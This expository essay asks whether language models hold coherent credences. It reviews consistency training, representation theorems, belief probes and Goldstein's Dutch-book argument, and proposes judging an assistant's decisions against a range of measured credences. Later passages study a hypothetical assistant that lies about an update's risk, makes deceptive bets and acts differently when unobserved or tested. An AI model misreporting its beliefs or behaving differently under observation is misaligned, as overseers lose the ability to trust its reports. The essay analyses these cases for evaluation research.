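Before training, when the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Deciding at random would produce a contradiction half the time. The larger models did hardly better than the smaller ones. Reasoning reduced the rate to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but the smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

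The stated probabilities also moved when payoffs appeared, but some of that movement was inevitable because the models' answers are partly random. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much by repeating prompts. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ₁ in the decision prompt and σ₂ in the plain probability question, the average absolute difference between one decision-time answer and the mean of five plain answers should be about

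floor = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

even if payoffs have no effect. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, converts the standard deviation of a normal distribution into an average absolute value. The researchers then removed the floor from the measured difference:

excess = √(difference² − floor²)

or 0 if the difference is smaller than the floor. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is about 0.09, and a measured difference of 0.20 leaves an excess of 0.18. The correction is approximate, partly because the models that answered without reasoning often repeated exactly the same number, which a normal distribution does not allow for. For those answers, the excess was between 0.16 and 0.24, so mentioning payoffs typically moved a probability by about 20 percentage points.

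The researchers then trained each model to give its own reference belief and the best act according to that belief. They never trained it on actual outcomes, so the training did not directly reward accuracy. Some versions learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write out their reasoning and the calculation. The researchers left five subjects out of training for every version, and also left out two framings for each version. For half of the versions, these two framings were the only ones of their type, such as the bet and a similar financial trade.

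After training, the versions that gave only the final answer made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities less often in every test. This improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects, where the error rate was at most 3 percentage points higher for five of the six models and lower for the sixth. It carried over less well to new framings, and 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability when training had included no framing of the same type.

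The stability of the probabilities showed the reverse pattern. Excess movement fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings added at most 0.02 to it, but it was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones. The models seem to have learned to ignore payoffs when estimating probabilities, but to do so best on subjects they were trained on.

Training with written reasoning produced the most coherent decisions on familiar framings. For the three models that already reasoned well, fewer than 2% of decisions contradicted the stated probability. But on unfamiliar types of framing, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when allowed to reason. They may have learned the calculations for particular framings instead of a more general method.

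Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a decision has no correct answer. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. Without both costs there is no threshold, so no probability can justify the choice. Without reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Further training for this task raised the figure to at least 85%, but these versions still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that gave both. The best results mostly came from using one version to check for missing costs and another, trained to reason, to make the decision. For five of the six models, this combination was right in 88% to 99% of cases.

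### Steadier beliefs or better test answers

Suppose an assistant puts an update's chance of failure at 0.05 in one session and 0.4 in another, and after training answers 0.2 in both. Training may have given it a steadier belief that also guides its decisions, or may only have taught it to state matching probabilities when asked, while its decisions depend on something else.

Training a model on a consistency test also makes passing it weaker evidence of steady beliefs. Suppose that before training, 90% of models with steady beliefs would pass and 10% of models without them would. Someone who gives a model a 50% chance of having steady beliefs should raise that to 90% if it passes. If training raises the pass rate among models without steady beliefs to 80%, the same result should raise the 50% only to about 53%. Paleka and colleagues warn of this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says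 that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

One test that could help distinguish the two possibilities is to check rules that training did not target. ArbitrageForecaster did not reliably improve on these. Dragonevskiy's models did better on one, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average arbitrage profit on such comparisons fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, but this is weak evidence because the profit was already so small. In the one experiment that reports probabilities of two claims both being true, those probabilities were no more coherent after training than before.

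Changing the wording gives clearer evidence. Dragonevskiy repeated the training with another model, Phi-3.5, and then tested it with a phrase for negation that it had not been trained on. The median arbitrage profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalties. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the exact phrase, though both phrases appeared in similar templates.

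A tester also has to check that the probabilities are still informative. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* measured a Qwen model's confidence in its answers to two-step questions, and in its answers to the second step alone when given the answer to the first. The model should be at least as confident on the second step as on the whole question. Its stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, while confidence measured by agreement among 16 repeated answers broke it on 31%. The stated numbers did better only because nearly all of them were close to 1. The untrained 7B model in Dragonevskiy's study also seemed coherent partly because its confidence was extreme. Brier scores on new questions would expose a model that had become coherent by giving extreme probabilities or by always answering 0.5.

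The most revealing test would ask for decisions without asking for probabilities. Yamin and colleagues had their models write a probability just before each decision, so a model could have learned to compare the number it had just written with a threshold. If training had given the model a steadier belief, the probability it states in one session should also predict its decisions in other sessions where nobody mentions probability. The sufficiency test could then show whether those decisions contain information about the outcome that the stated probability lacks. If they contain as much of this extra information as before training, the training has probably changed what the model reports more than what it acts on.

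Changing the evidence would show whether a model had only learned to repeat its earlier numbers, which would be enough to pass a test of stability. If the student at risk of dropping out had passed every course instead of none, the stated probability should fall, and the model should become less likely to pay for support.

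## Whether coherent choices show a genuine credence

Suppose a model passes every test so far. Its bets allow no Dutch book, the probabilities it states in one session predict its decisions in others, and both change when the evidence does. It is tempting to conclude that the model has credences, by the following argument:

1. The model's choices are coherent, meaning that they satisfy axioms such as Savage's.
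2. If an agent's choices satisfy these axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function by which the agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
3. So the model's credences are the numbers given by that probability function.

Experiments can establish that a model's choices are coherent only for the choices tested. A mathematical result called a representation theorem shows that coherent choices can be described as maximizing expected utility under some probability function, though that function is unique only if outcomes are worth the same in every state. Even if we grant both the coherence and the theorem, it doesn't follow that the model has the credences the function assigns, because a description can fit the model's choices without being true of whatever produces them.

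### A description that fits and a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that a cash machine isn't a human bank teller just because we can describe it as one who never gets tired. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the representation theorem yields the same probabilities as before the blow, although he no longer has those credences.

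Holmes's condition would be impossible if credences and utilities were simply whatever produces a person's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this view of them is a further assumption, either an empirical claim or a definition. As an empirical claim about people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. People who know that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. As a definition, the assumption avoids this conflict, but "credence" would no longer mean the confidence that we wanted to know about.

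The empirical claim might be closer to the truth for language models than for people. Meacham and Weisberg would accept an approximate version of it if no equally simple theory described the choices better, but they think that rivals such as prospect theory describe people's choices better. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number predicted the best models' answers as well as the more complicated alternatives they tried. This is the right kind of evidence, although they did not include prospect theory in the comparison.

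Eriksson and Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), also deny that credences can be inferred from preferences. They imagine a monk who has opinions about what will happen but no preferences. He seems to have credences, yet no choice could reveal them. If a language model had opinions but no preferences, its bets would show only how it responds to instructions about bets.

### The same choices on another scale

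The theorem also doesn't require degrees of belief to be probabilities. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda argues that the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

Suppose an assistant managing a company's servers has a credence of 0.2 that an update will fail and 0.8 that it will succeed. A failed update costs 100 and postponing costs 10. Installing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the assistant postpones. We could also describe the same assistant as having degrees of belief of 0.04 and 0.64, the squares of those credences, and as weighting each outcome by the square root of its degree of belief. The weighted cost of installing is then √0.04 × 100 = 20, so the assistant postpones under this description too.

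The two descriptions imply the same choice in every situation the assistant could face. But the squared values, 0.04 and 0.64, add up to 0.68 rather than 1, so the assistant is coherent on one description and incoherent on the other. Its response to new evidence can't show which description is right either, because Bayesian updating divides one probability by another, and dividing their squares gives the square of the original result. Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme rescaling, 1 / (1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.2 into −0.75 and 0.8 into 3.

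Perhaps these representations are just different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concludes that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the representations share. On this view, the agent is more confident of success than of failure, but there is no fact about how much more. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People don't hesitate when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain this.

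Comparisons with known chances can recover much of what they want. Suppose one card is drawn from 100, of which 10 are marked. Whether the assistant is more confident that the update will fail than that the card will be marked is the same in every representation. If it is more confident that the update will fail, and it weighs losses as the company does, it should postpone the update. This holds whether its confidence is "really" 0.2 or 0.04, because the rescaling applies to both the update and the cards and preserves their order.

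In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott extends Zynda's example and asks when two such representations are just different ways of saying the same thing. The question matters for language models because weaker models may have degrees of belief that they do not hold directly as probabilities. Smolin and Wilder suggest this because one hidden number accounts for much of these models' behaviour, but their decision thresholds are often far from the instructed ones.

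### Belief as successful prediction

Interpretivists think these objections rest on too strict a standard for belief. On their view, if describing a system as having certain beliefs successfully predicts its behavior, no further fact determines whether the description is true. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an opponent can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, without knowing anything about its circuits. On the definition in Goldstein and Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

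An interpretivist can easily reject the hypothesis that the cash machine is a human teller, because it can't answer questions that a teller could, such as how its weekend was. The Holmes case is harder. If his conversation and fears had become Moriarty's, an interpreter could use them as evidence of his new beliefs. But if nothing he ever did or said would reveal Moriarty's outlook, an interpretivist has to deny that he has it. Realists about belief find this denial implausible for a person, but it is less clearly wrong for a language model, because we have few prior convictions about what language models believe.

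On this view, having beliefs is a matter of degree, and experiments can test whether a model has them. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's results give good reason to think that the strongest models have beliefs about kidney disease and the other subjects tested.

However, the definition, taken literally, gives the model two credences, because the price of 0.50 for a ticket on a patient's illness fitted either 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the model's values. David Lewis's principle of charity could help to choose between them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) quotes his advice to attribute even those errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training. If one in five similar patients was ill, an interpreter should favour 0.2.

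Interpreting an assistant's choices charitably makes its unreasonable beliefs harder to find. If an assistant installs an update that the evidence suggests will probably fail, a charitable interpreter assumes that it knew the risk and did not mind an outage. The interpreter would then mistake a careless but well-meaning assistant for one with bad values.

A familiar objection to interpretivism involves a machine that only looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. The machine would be as predictable as a thinking person, but it seems to have no beliefs. A language model differs from this machine because it answers questions that nobody wrote down in advance. Still, the example suggests that how a system produces its answers matters, and researchers can examine this directly in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT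 Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

### Four standards for an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is enough to identify a model's beliefs. A model can't receive the money it wins, and in 2024 they thought models had too narrow a range of behaviour and no long-term plans. The point about plans applies less to software agents that carry out long tasks, but Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal doesn't depend on it. They think researchers should look for a representation of truth inside the model, since researchers can read and alter every number there.

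Researchers usually look for beliefs in a model's internal activity with a probe, which is a small separate program. The probe receives some of that activity while the model processes a sentence, but not the sentence itself, and outputs whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that what a probe finds is more like a belief the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

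Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

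The accuracy requirement also seems to rule out a model with sincere but mostly false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a developer could give a model terrible beliefs by controlling its training data, and that reasonableness might be the better standard in principle. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test. The requirement applies only to suitable questions, so a model can still meet it while being wrong about a software update.

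Coherence requires the representation to obey the probability axioms approximately, to give the same result for sentences with the same meaning, and to extend to combinations of sentences. Researchers can test it without knowing which sentences are true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence as their main criterion to search for beliefs inside models. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the resulting method was fragile, and argued that too many features besides belief are coherent. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

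The negation rule, which requires a probe's outputs for a claim and its negation to add up to 1, is especially easy to satisfy. A probe satisfies it by outputting 1 for claims that most Westerners believe and 0 for claims whose negations they believe. A probe that tracks what is true in a particular story also satisfies it, provided that the story is consistent and settles every question. Such a probe satisfies all the other axioms too, because within the story exactly one of any claim and its negation is true, "A and B" is true when both parts are, and so on. Testing more complicated sentences would therefore never reveal that the probe was tracking truth in the story rather than truth about the world.

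Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a probe works for both cities and plants, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since a scattered representation may track the truth but be useless to us. That usefulness is a poor reason to say that a model without uniformity has no beliefs, since people's beliefs may be scattered too.

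The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher reverses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This standard comes closest to what matters in a decision, but it is the hardest to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both perform better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

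### Reading credences from the word "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by how probable assent is relative to dissent when someone asks the model a question, so they need neither probes nor preferences. Credences defined this way need not be coherent. A model's probabilities of assenting to a claim and to its negation may not add up to one, and they would count this against its rationality while still attributing credences to it.

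They also ask which models have beliefs at all. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in an imagining, such as picturing oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed if they predict the text, whether or not they are true, so they would not be beliefs even if they represented the world accurately. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change this by making truth part of what the states are for.

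Herrmann and Levinstein reason differently about what training implies. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still came to track the truth in some areas because it helped them do so. A text predictor might likewise come to track the truth because it helps predict text. The two papers can agree on what happens inside such a model and disagree on whether to call it belief. For predicting a decision, it seems enough that the model tracks the truth and uses the result. The purpose of a state matters more when criticising the model for being wrong or incoherent.

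Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. Their argument also does not show that the probability of "yes" guides anything except the answer to a question. Pal and colleagues found that token probabilities predicted bets poorly, and a probability that does not affect how the model acts is hardly a credence, even if its purpose is sensible.

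### A character, a calculation and a lie

Suppose a user tells a model to play an astrologer who is sure that a comet will ruin the harvest. In character, the model pays up to 0.90 for a ticket on a poor harvest and up to 0.10 for a ticket on a good one. Its bets are coherent, so by the argument from representation it has a credence of 0.9 in a poor harvest. But the model might have a credence of 0.2 and be portraying someone more confident.

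Both explanations fit the bets in the story, so a tester has to look outside it. If the user pauses the game to ask whether a real farm needs extra insurance because of a comet, a model that shared the astrologer's belief would recommend it. An interpretivist can prefer whichever explanation fits both the advice and the bets. But if a developer had trained the model to give the astrologer's answer in every setting, including when advising real farmers, the hypothesis of a hidden credence of 0.2 would no longer predict anything. The interpretivist would then conclude that the model shares the astrologer's belief.

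A probe might not distinguish "true according to the astrologer" from "true", because the astrologer is right about most things. The two agree about the capital of France, and tests will show a difference only if they include questions about comets.

A model can give coherent answers by picking one probability arbitrarily and calculating the others from it. Suppose someone asks a model a dozen related questions about the profits of a company it knows nothing about. It might put the probability of a profit next year at 0.3 in one session and 0.6 in another, and work out the other answers correctly each time. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence when it received all its questions together could have arisen this way, and training against Dutch books may teach this skill.

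A number that a model makes up on the spot could still become a credence, just as people sometimes form opinions only when asked. One could test whether the number guides the model by changing the written 0.3 to 0.6 in a copy of the conversation and asking for investment advice. If the advice changes, the model is using the number, but a spreadsheet would also use whatever figure someone typed into it. It would be better evidence of belief if the model lowered its estimate, without instructions, after reading that the company had lost its largest customer, because merely keeping its figures consistent would not require changing the first one.

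Deception is the hardest case. The assistant that lied about the update, stating a 0.05 probability of failure when its credence was 0.4, might also try to seem sincere by selling tickets for 0.05 that pay 1 if the update fails. It expects to lose 0.35 per ticket, but that won't deter it if the tickets pay in points it doesn't care about. Its bets are then coherent and match its stated probability, but both misrepresent its credence.

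The argument from representation fails here because it uses only the choices that the assistant lets others see. Suppose a backup costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth making if the chance of failure is above 0.1. An assistant that cares about avoiding an outage, though not enough to postpone, has a reason to make the backup when it thinks nobody is watching. A credence of 0.4 would explain this choice, whereas 0.05 would not. An interpretivist can therefore account for a lie as long as the liar behaves differently in some situation. In practice, that behaviour is hard to observe because the assistant may recognise a test.

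Hofweber and colleagues' definition does not cover lying models. They note that saying a model lies requires some way to make sense of its beliefs apart from the text it produces, and that it is unclear whether there is one. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model may be lying, because a deceiver has to keep track of the truth to decide what to hide. But a probe could easily find what the model is going to assert instead of what it takes to be true. These are the same whenever the model is honest, so researchers would need examples of known lies to separate them.

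### Whose belief it is

If an assistant puts an update's chance of failure at 0.05 in one session and 0.4 in another, the answers are incoherent only if the same believer gave both. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates for the believer from recent philosophical work: the model itself, defined by its weights (the parameters fixed in training); an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation; and a persona, such as the astrologer or the helpful assistant that a chatbot normally plays.

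It makes sense to attribute general knowledge, such as the belief that Paris is in France, to the model's weights, because every conversation starts from them. It makes little sense to attribute a belief about tonight's server update to them, since the model learns about the server only from its context. The same weights also let the model write as an astrologer or an astronomer on request, and it would be odd to say that one believer held both views of comets.

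Treating each conversation as a separate believer avoids these problems. It fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on the reasoning already in its context. But a consistency check across separate sessions then measures whether different believers agree. Two instances that give the same claim probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4 disagree, as two doctors might, and neither need be irrational. The disagreement still matters to a company that relies on both, because someone could exploit their combined bets.

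Personas don't correspond one-to-one with conversations. A helpful assistant may give much the same answers in thousands of sessions, while a model writing a dialogue may voice a doctor and a patient who disagree in one session. Attributing beliefs to personas simply explains the case of the astrologer, who believes in the comet although the assistant does not. It is less useful when the persona is a pretence, because the command to install an update may depend on information that the persona denies having.

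For a particular decision, the conversation in which the model made it seems the best unit to examine, because it contains the evidence and reasoning that could have led to that decision. The boundary is not always clear. An agent that saves notes and reads them in its next session carries over some of its beliefs, so an investigator would have to include the notes.

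## What incoherence means for judging alignment by a model's own beliefs

An investigator may want to know whether an assistant was right, by its own credences, to install a software update. One way to find out is to question the assistant in copies of the conversation where it made the decision. But it may put the chance of failure at 0.05 in one copy and 0.20 in another, or give probabilities within a single copy that are inconsistent with each other. The right conclusion depends on why the answers are incoherent.

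### Five explanations of incoherent answers

The model may have no belief about the update, or it may have one belief that each question measures imprecisely. Different wordings may call up different beliefs. The model may also not have worked out what its beliefs imply, or it may misreport its beliefs.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | Answers follow the wording or the order of the options, and answers to one question do not help to predict answers to another | Change the evidence and see whether all the answers move together |
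| One belief, noisy answers | Repeating a question produces as much spread as rewording it | Average many answers to each question and see whether the violation shrinks |
| Several beliefs | Each wording gets stable answers that fit together, but the wordings disagree | Ask the full set of related questions, and for a decision, in each wording |
| Limited reasoning | Violations grow with the number of steps needed to connect the questions | Allow more reasoning, or point out the connection |
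| Misreporting | Stated probabilities err in the direction that suits the model | Change what the model stands to gain from a report, and compare its reports with decisions it has no reason to disguise |

Noise is the easiest cause to test for, by averaging repeated answers. Suppose an assistant's probabilities for failure and success add up to 1.2, and single answers have a standard deviation of 0.08. The average of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.02, so if the two averages still add up to 1.2, noise is not the cause. In GPT-5.1's forecasts, averaging removed most of the squared error for pairs of opposites but only about a fifth for larger sets of options. Averaging cannot remove an error that always goes in the same direction, such as a pull towards 0.5.

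Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence against the idea that a model holds several separate beliefs about the same thing. If bets had drawn on one belief and direct questions on another, adding a second hidden number should have improved their predictions, but it did not. This result covers only the wordings they tested, and their test would also have missed two beliefs that always rise and fall together.

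Limited reasoning is harder to establish, because a model with no belief can also make its answers consistent once someone points out how the questions are connected. Improvement that extends to connections nobody mentioned is better evidence. The explanations can also be true together, since a model may reason too little about a noisy belief and then distort its report.

### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is inevitable

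The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system that predicts the next word will always be open to Dutch books, however capable it becomes. In his main example, a model spreads its credence over three hypotheses about the probabilities of A and B, two events that cannot both happen.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
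| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Suppose someone asks the model for the probabilities of A, B, and "A or B" in separate sessions. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, following hypothesis 1. But it will answer 30% for "A or B", because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. At those prices, it will buy a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would use the weighted averages, which are coherent.

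Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with. Each choice works like a majority vote among the rankings, and majority votes can be circular even when every ranking is consistent.

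Goldstein assumes that the model selects its reply using its token probabilities. This is true of current language models, but it describes only the last step. A model that reasons before answering can first write down the three hypotheses and calculate the average, which makes "21%" by far the most likely continuation.

Goldstein also assumes that the model's token probabilities stay spread over several answers. Human writing about probabilities varies, so an accurate predictor of text should vary too, and training usually includes a penalty on extreme predictions. This seems to be the weakest premise. A predictor can become almost certain of the next word when only one continuation is likely, as after "2 + 2 =". Developers also train chatbots further for purposes other than resembling human text. Goldstein calls this further training irrelevant to his argument, but if it uses a reward based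 on squared error, the average reward is highest when the model states its weighted average every time. A little randomness would remain, but if the answers for A only varied between 20% and 22%, a bettor who bought from one session and sold to another could gain at most $2 per $100 ticket.

Another premise is that token probabilities are consistent across answers that mean the same thing. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence and considers it a requirement of ideal rationality. He cites models that learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but could not name the first woman in space, a fault that became rarer in larger models. He accepts that his argument would not apply to a model that violated semantic coherence in just the right way. After answering "no"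 about A and about B, it could also answer "no" about "A or B", although this would make it worse at predicting text.

If the premise holds and the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1, its average answers will be 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Enough averaging should therefore remove the incoherence that Goldstein predicts for sampled answers, a consequence he does not discuss. Averaging did not remove most of GPT-5.1's incoherence over larger sets of options, so his mechanism is probably not its main cause.

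Finally, the argument depends on comparing answers across separate sessions. Goldstein agrees that nothing prevents a model from being coherent within one conversation, where it can fit each answer to the earlier ones, and he suggests that each conversation might be a separate agent. If the conversation is the right unit for judging a decision, his argument does not rule out that the decision was based on coherent credences.

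Another reply is that a model has coherent internal credences that its answers don't show, such as those Hofweber and colleagues derive from token probabilities. Goldstein answers that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas a language model selects words because they are probable. But the words could be probable because the model has calculated which act is best, which he grants is possible in principle. He still objects that the outputs would lack the regularity we expect of action. Smolin and Wilder's results count against this objection for the strongest models, whose choices in an unfamiliar framing were predictable from a single number. Goldstein's argument shows that a model will be incoherent if it reports its best guess in each of many separate sessions, but language models don't have to work that way.

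### Why no reasoner is fully coherent about logic

Some incoherence would remain under any design. The probability axioms require that if A implies B, A is no more probable than B. Since everything implies a logical truth, every logical truth must have a probability of 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, which is incoherent whether the claim is true or false. Faster computers would help with some questions, but no program can give coherent probabilities to all statements of arithmetic, because it could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible.

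In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, which applies the requirement only once the reasoner has established that A implies B. It leaves open which probabilities are reasonable before then. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that requiring a rational agent to respect every obvious implication would demand too much. If A obviously implies B and B obviously implies C, the agent's credence in A can't exceed its credence in B, which can't exceed its credence in C. A long proof is a chain of such steps, so an agent that respects each step must also respect the final result, however surprising.

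Elga and Rayo's solution is to give an agent several credence functions, each coherent and each active in different conditions. They describe someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" and would say at once that it is an English word, but cannot complete a crossword entry that ends in "MT". This person can use the information for one purpose but not for another. Such an agent acts rationally if it maximises expected utility using whichever credences are active when it chooses.

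Garrabrant and colleagues keep a single set of probabilities but replace coherence with a weaker condition. They imagine a market that sets a price each day for every statement in a formal language, while a slow process publishes proofs. A trader exploits the market if the trader's possible losses are limited but the possible gains are not, counting at each point only the outcomes that the proofs published so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit using a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

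Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only the money spent before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 0.50 a day without end, so the market is not a logical inductor. But if the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 1.2 for 1,000 days and to 1 from then on, a trader who sells one share of each every day makes 200 in total. This trader has a Dutch book on each of the first 1,000 days but doesn't exploit the market, because the profit is bounded.

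Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π has a particular value, if no efficient method can predict that digit. They also call it impractical because it wastes computing power and its guarantees concern the long run, so it may be badly incoherent at any given time.

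We therefore cannot use the criterion to certify a language model's answers today, but it does suggest which kinds of incoherence are excusable. A model with fixed parameters does not learn from the bets it loses, so if its probabilities for failure and success add up to 1.2 in every new session, a trader can keep winning the same simple bet indefinitely. Missing a contradiction that takes a long proof to find is more excusable.

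### Degrees of incoherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that getting closer to coherence is useful even if perfect coherence is out of reach. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent's credences more accurate. Staffel adds that these changes also reduce the loss that a bettor could guarantee the agent suffers.

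Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that a smaller guaranteed loss does not mean better decisions. He discusses a man who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them reduces his total squared error from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, and removes the Dutch book.

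He now chooses between two gambles. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second is better if the probability of heads is below one third. Using his original credence in heads, he picks the second gamble, which is worth 4.6 on average. With a credence of 0.5, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8. He would do better to keep his original credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. So when judging a particular decision, the amount of incoherence matters less than whether the credences fall on both sides of the decision threshold.

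### A verdict from a range of credences

A failed update costs the company 100 and a postponement costs 10, so postponing is better when the probability of failure is above 0.1. Suppose an investigator's measurements of the assistant's credence in failure range from 0.15 to 0.30. By those credences, going ahead had an expected cost of 15 to 30, compared with 10 for postponing. Going ahead was therefore wrong by every credence in the range, and the investigator doesn't need to know which was the real one.

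If the measurements run from 0.05 to 0.20, the expected cost of going ahead was between 5 and 20, and the measurements don't settle whether the assistant should be excused or condemned. If evaluators could choose which credence to use, the developer would be tempted to excuse the assistant by citing 0.05, and a customer who had lost money would be tempted to condemn it by citing 0.20.

This suggests that an evaluator should check an act against every credence the measurements leave open. The act violates belief-relative alignment if, under each of these credences, some available alternative would have been better for the principal. It meets the standard if no alternative would have been better under any of them. Otherwise, the evaluator should withhold judgment.

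Applying the rule requires comparing the action with every available alternative. Suppose the assistant could also have made a quick backup before installing, at a cost of 3, which would have cut the loss from a failure to 20. The expected cost would then be 3 + 20p, which runs from 4 to 7 as p goes from 0.05 to 0.20. Installing without a backup has an expected cost of 100p, which is higher throughout that range. The assistant was therefore wrong to install without a backup, even though nobody can tell whether postponing would also have been better.

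The range of credences consistent with the measurements depends on why the answers are incoherent. If the answers are noisy measurements of one stable credence, the evaluator should estimate that credence instead of using the full spread. For example, 25 independent answers averaging 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.04 might run from 0.05 to 0.20, but the standard error of the average is only 0.008. The credence is then almost certainly above 0.1, so the model was wrong to go ahead. This calculation would be a mistake if the model reasoned its way to a separate credence in each conversation, because the average would be weak evidence of its credence in the conversation where it made the decision.

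If the model has different credences under different conditions, then under Elga and Rayo's rule the evaluator should use the one that was active when the model chose. They leave some freedom in how finely to divide the conditions, so an evaluator who gave every act its own condition could always assign a credence that made the act rational. The evaluator therefore needs evidence of the active credence other than the act itself, such as the model's answers in copies of the conversation taken just before the decision.

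If the model had not finished reasoning, the relevant credence is the one it had reached when it acted. If it had a motive to distort its reports, the evaluator should disregard them and infer its credence from its other decisions. If no belief predicts its answers, the model neither meets nor violates a standard based on its own beliefs, and the evaluator has to judge the act by its results or by the evidence that was available.

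Even a well-chosen range can mislead, because the gap between the lowest and highest answers can only grow as an investigator collects more. If 2% of answers are stray numbers, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, and with enough answers the range would become too wide to support a verdict. It is better to decide how many answers to collect and how to treat outliers before anyone knows how the update went. The company's costs may also be uncertain. If a failure could cost anything from 50 to 100, the threshold is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, and measurements from 0.15 to 0.30 are no longer conclusive.

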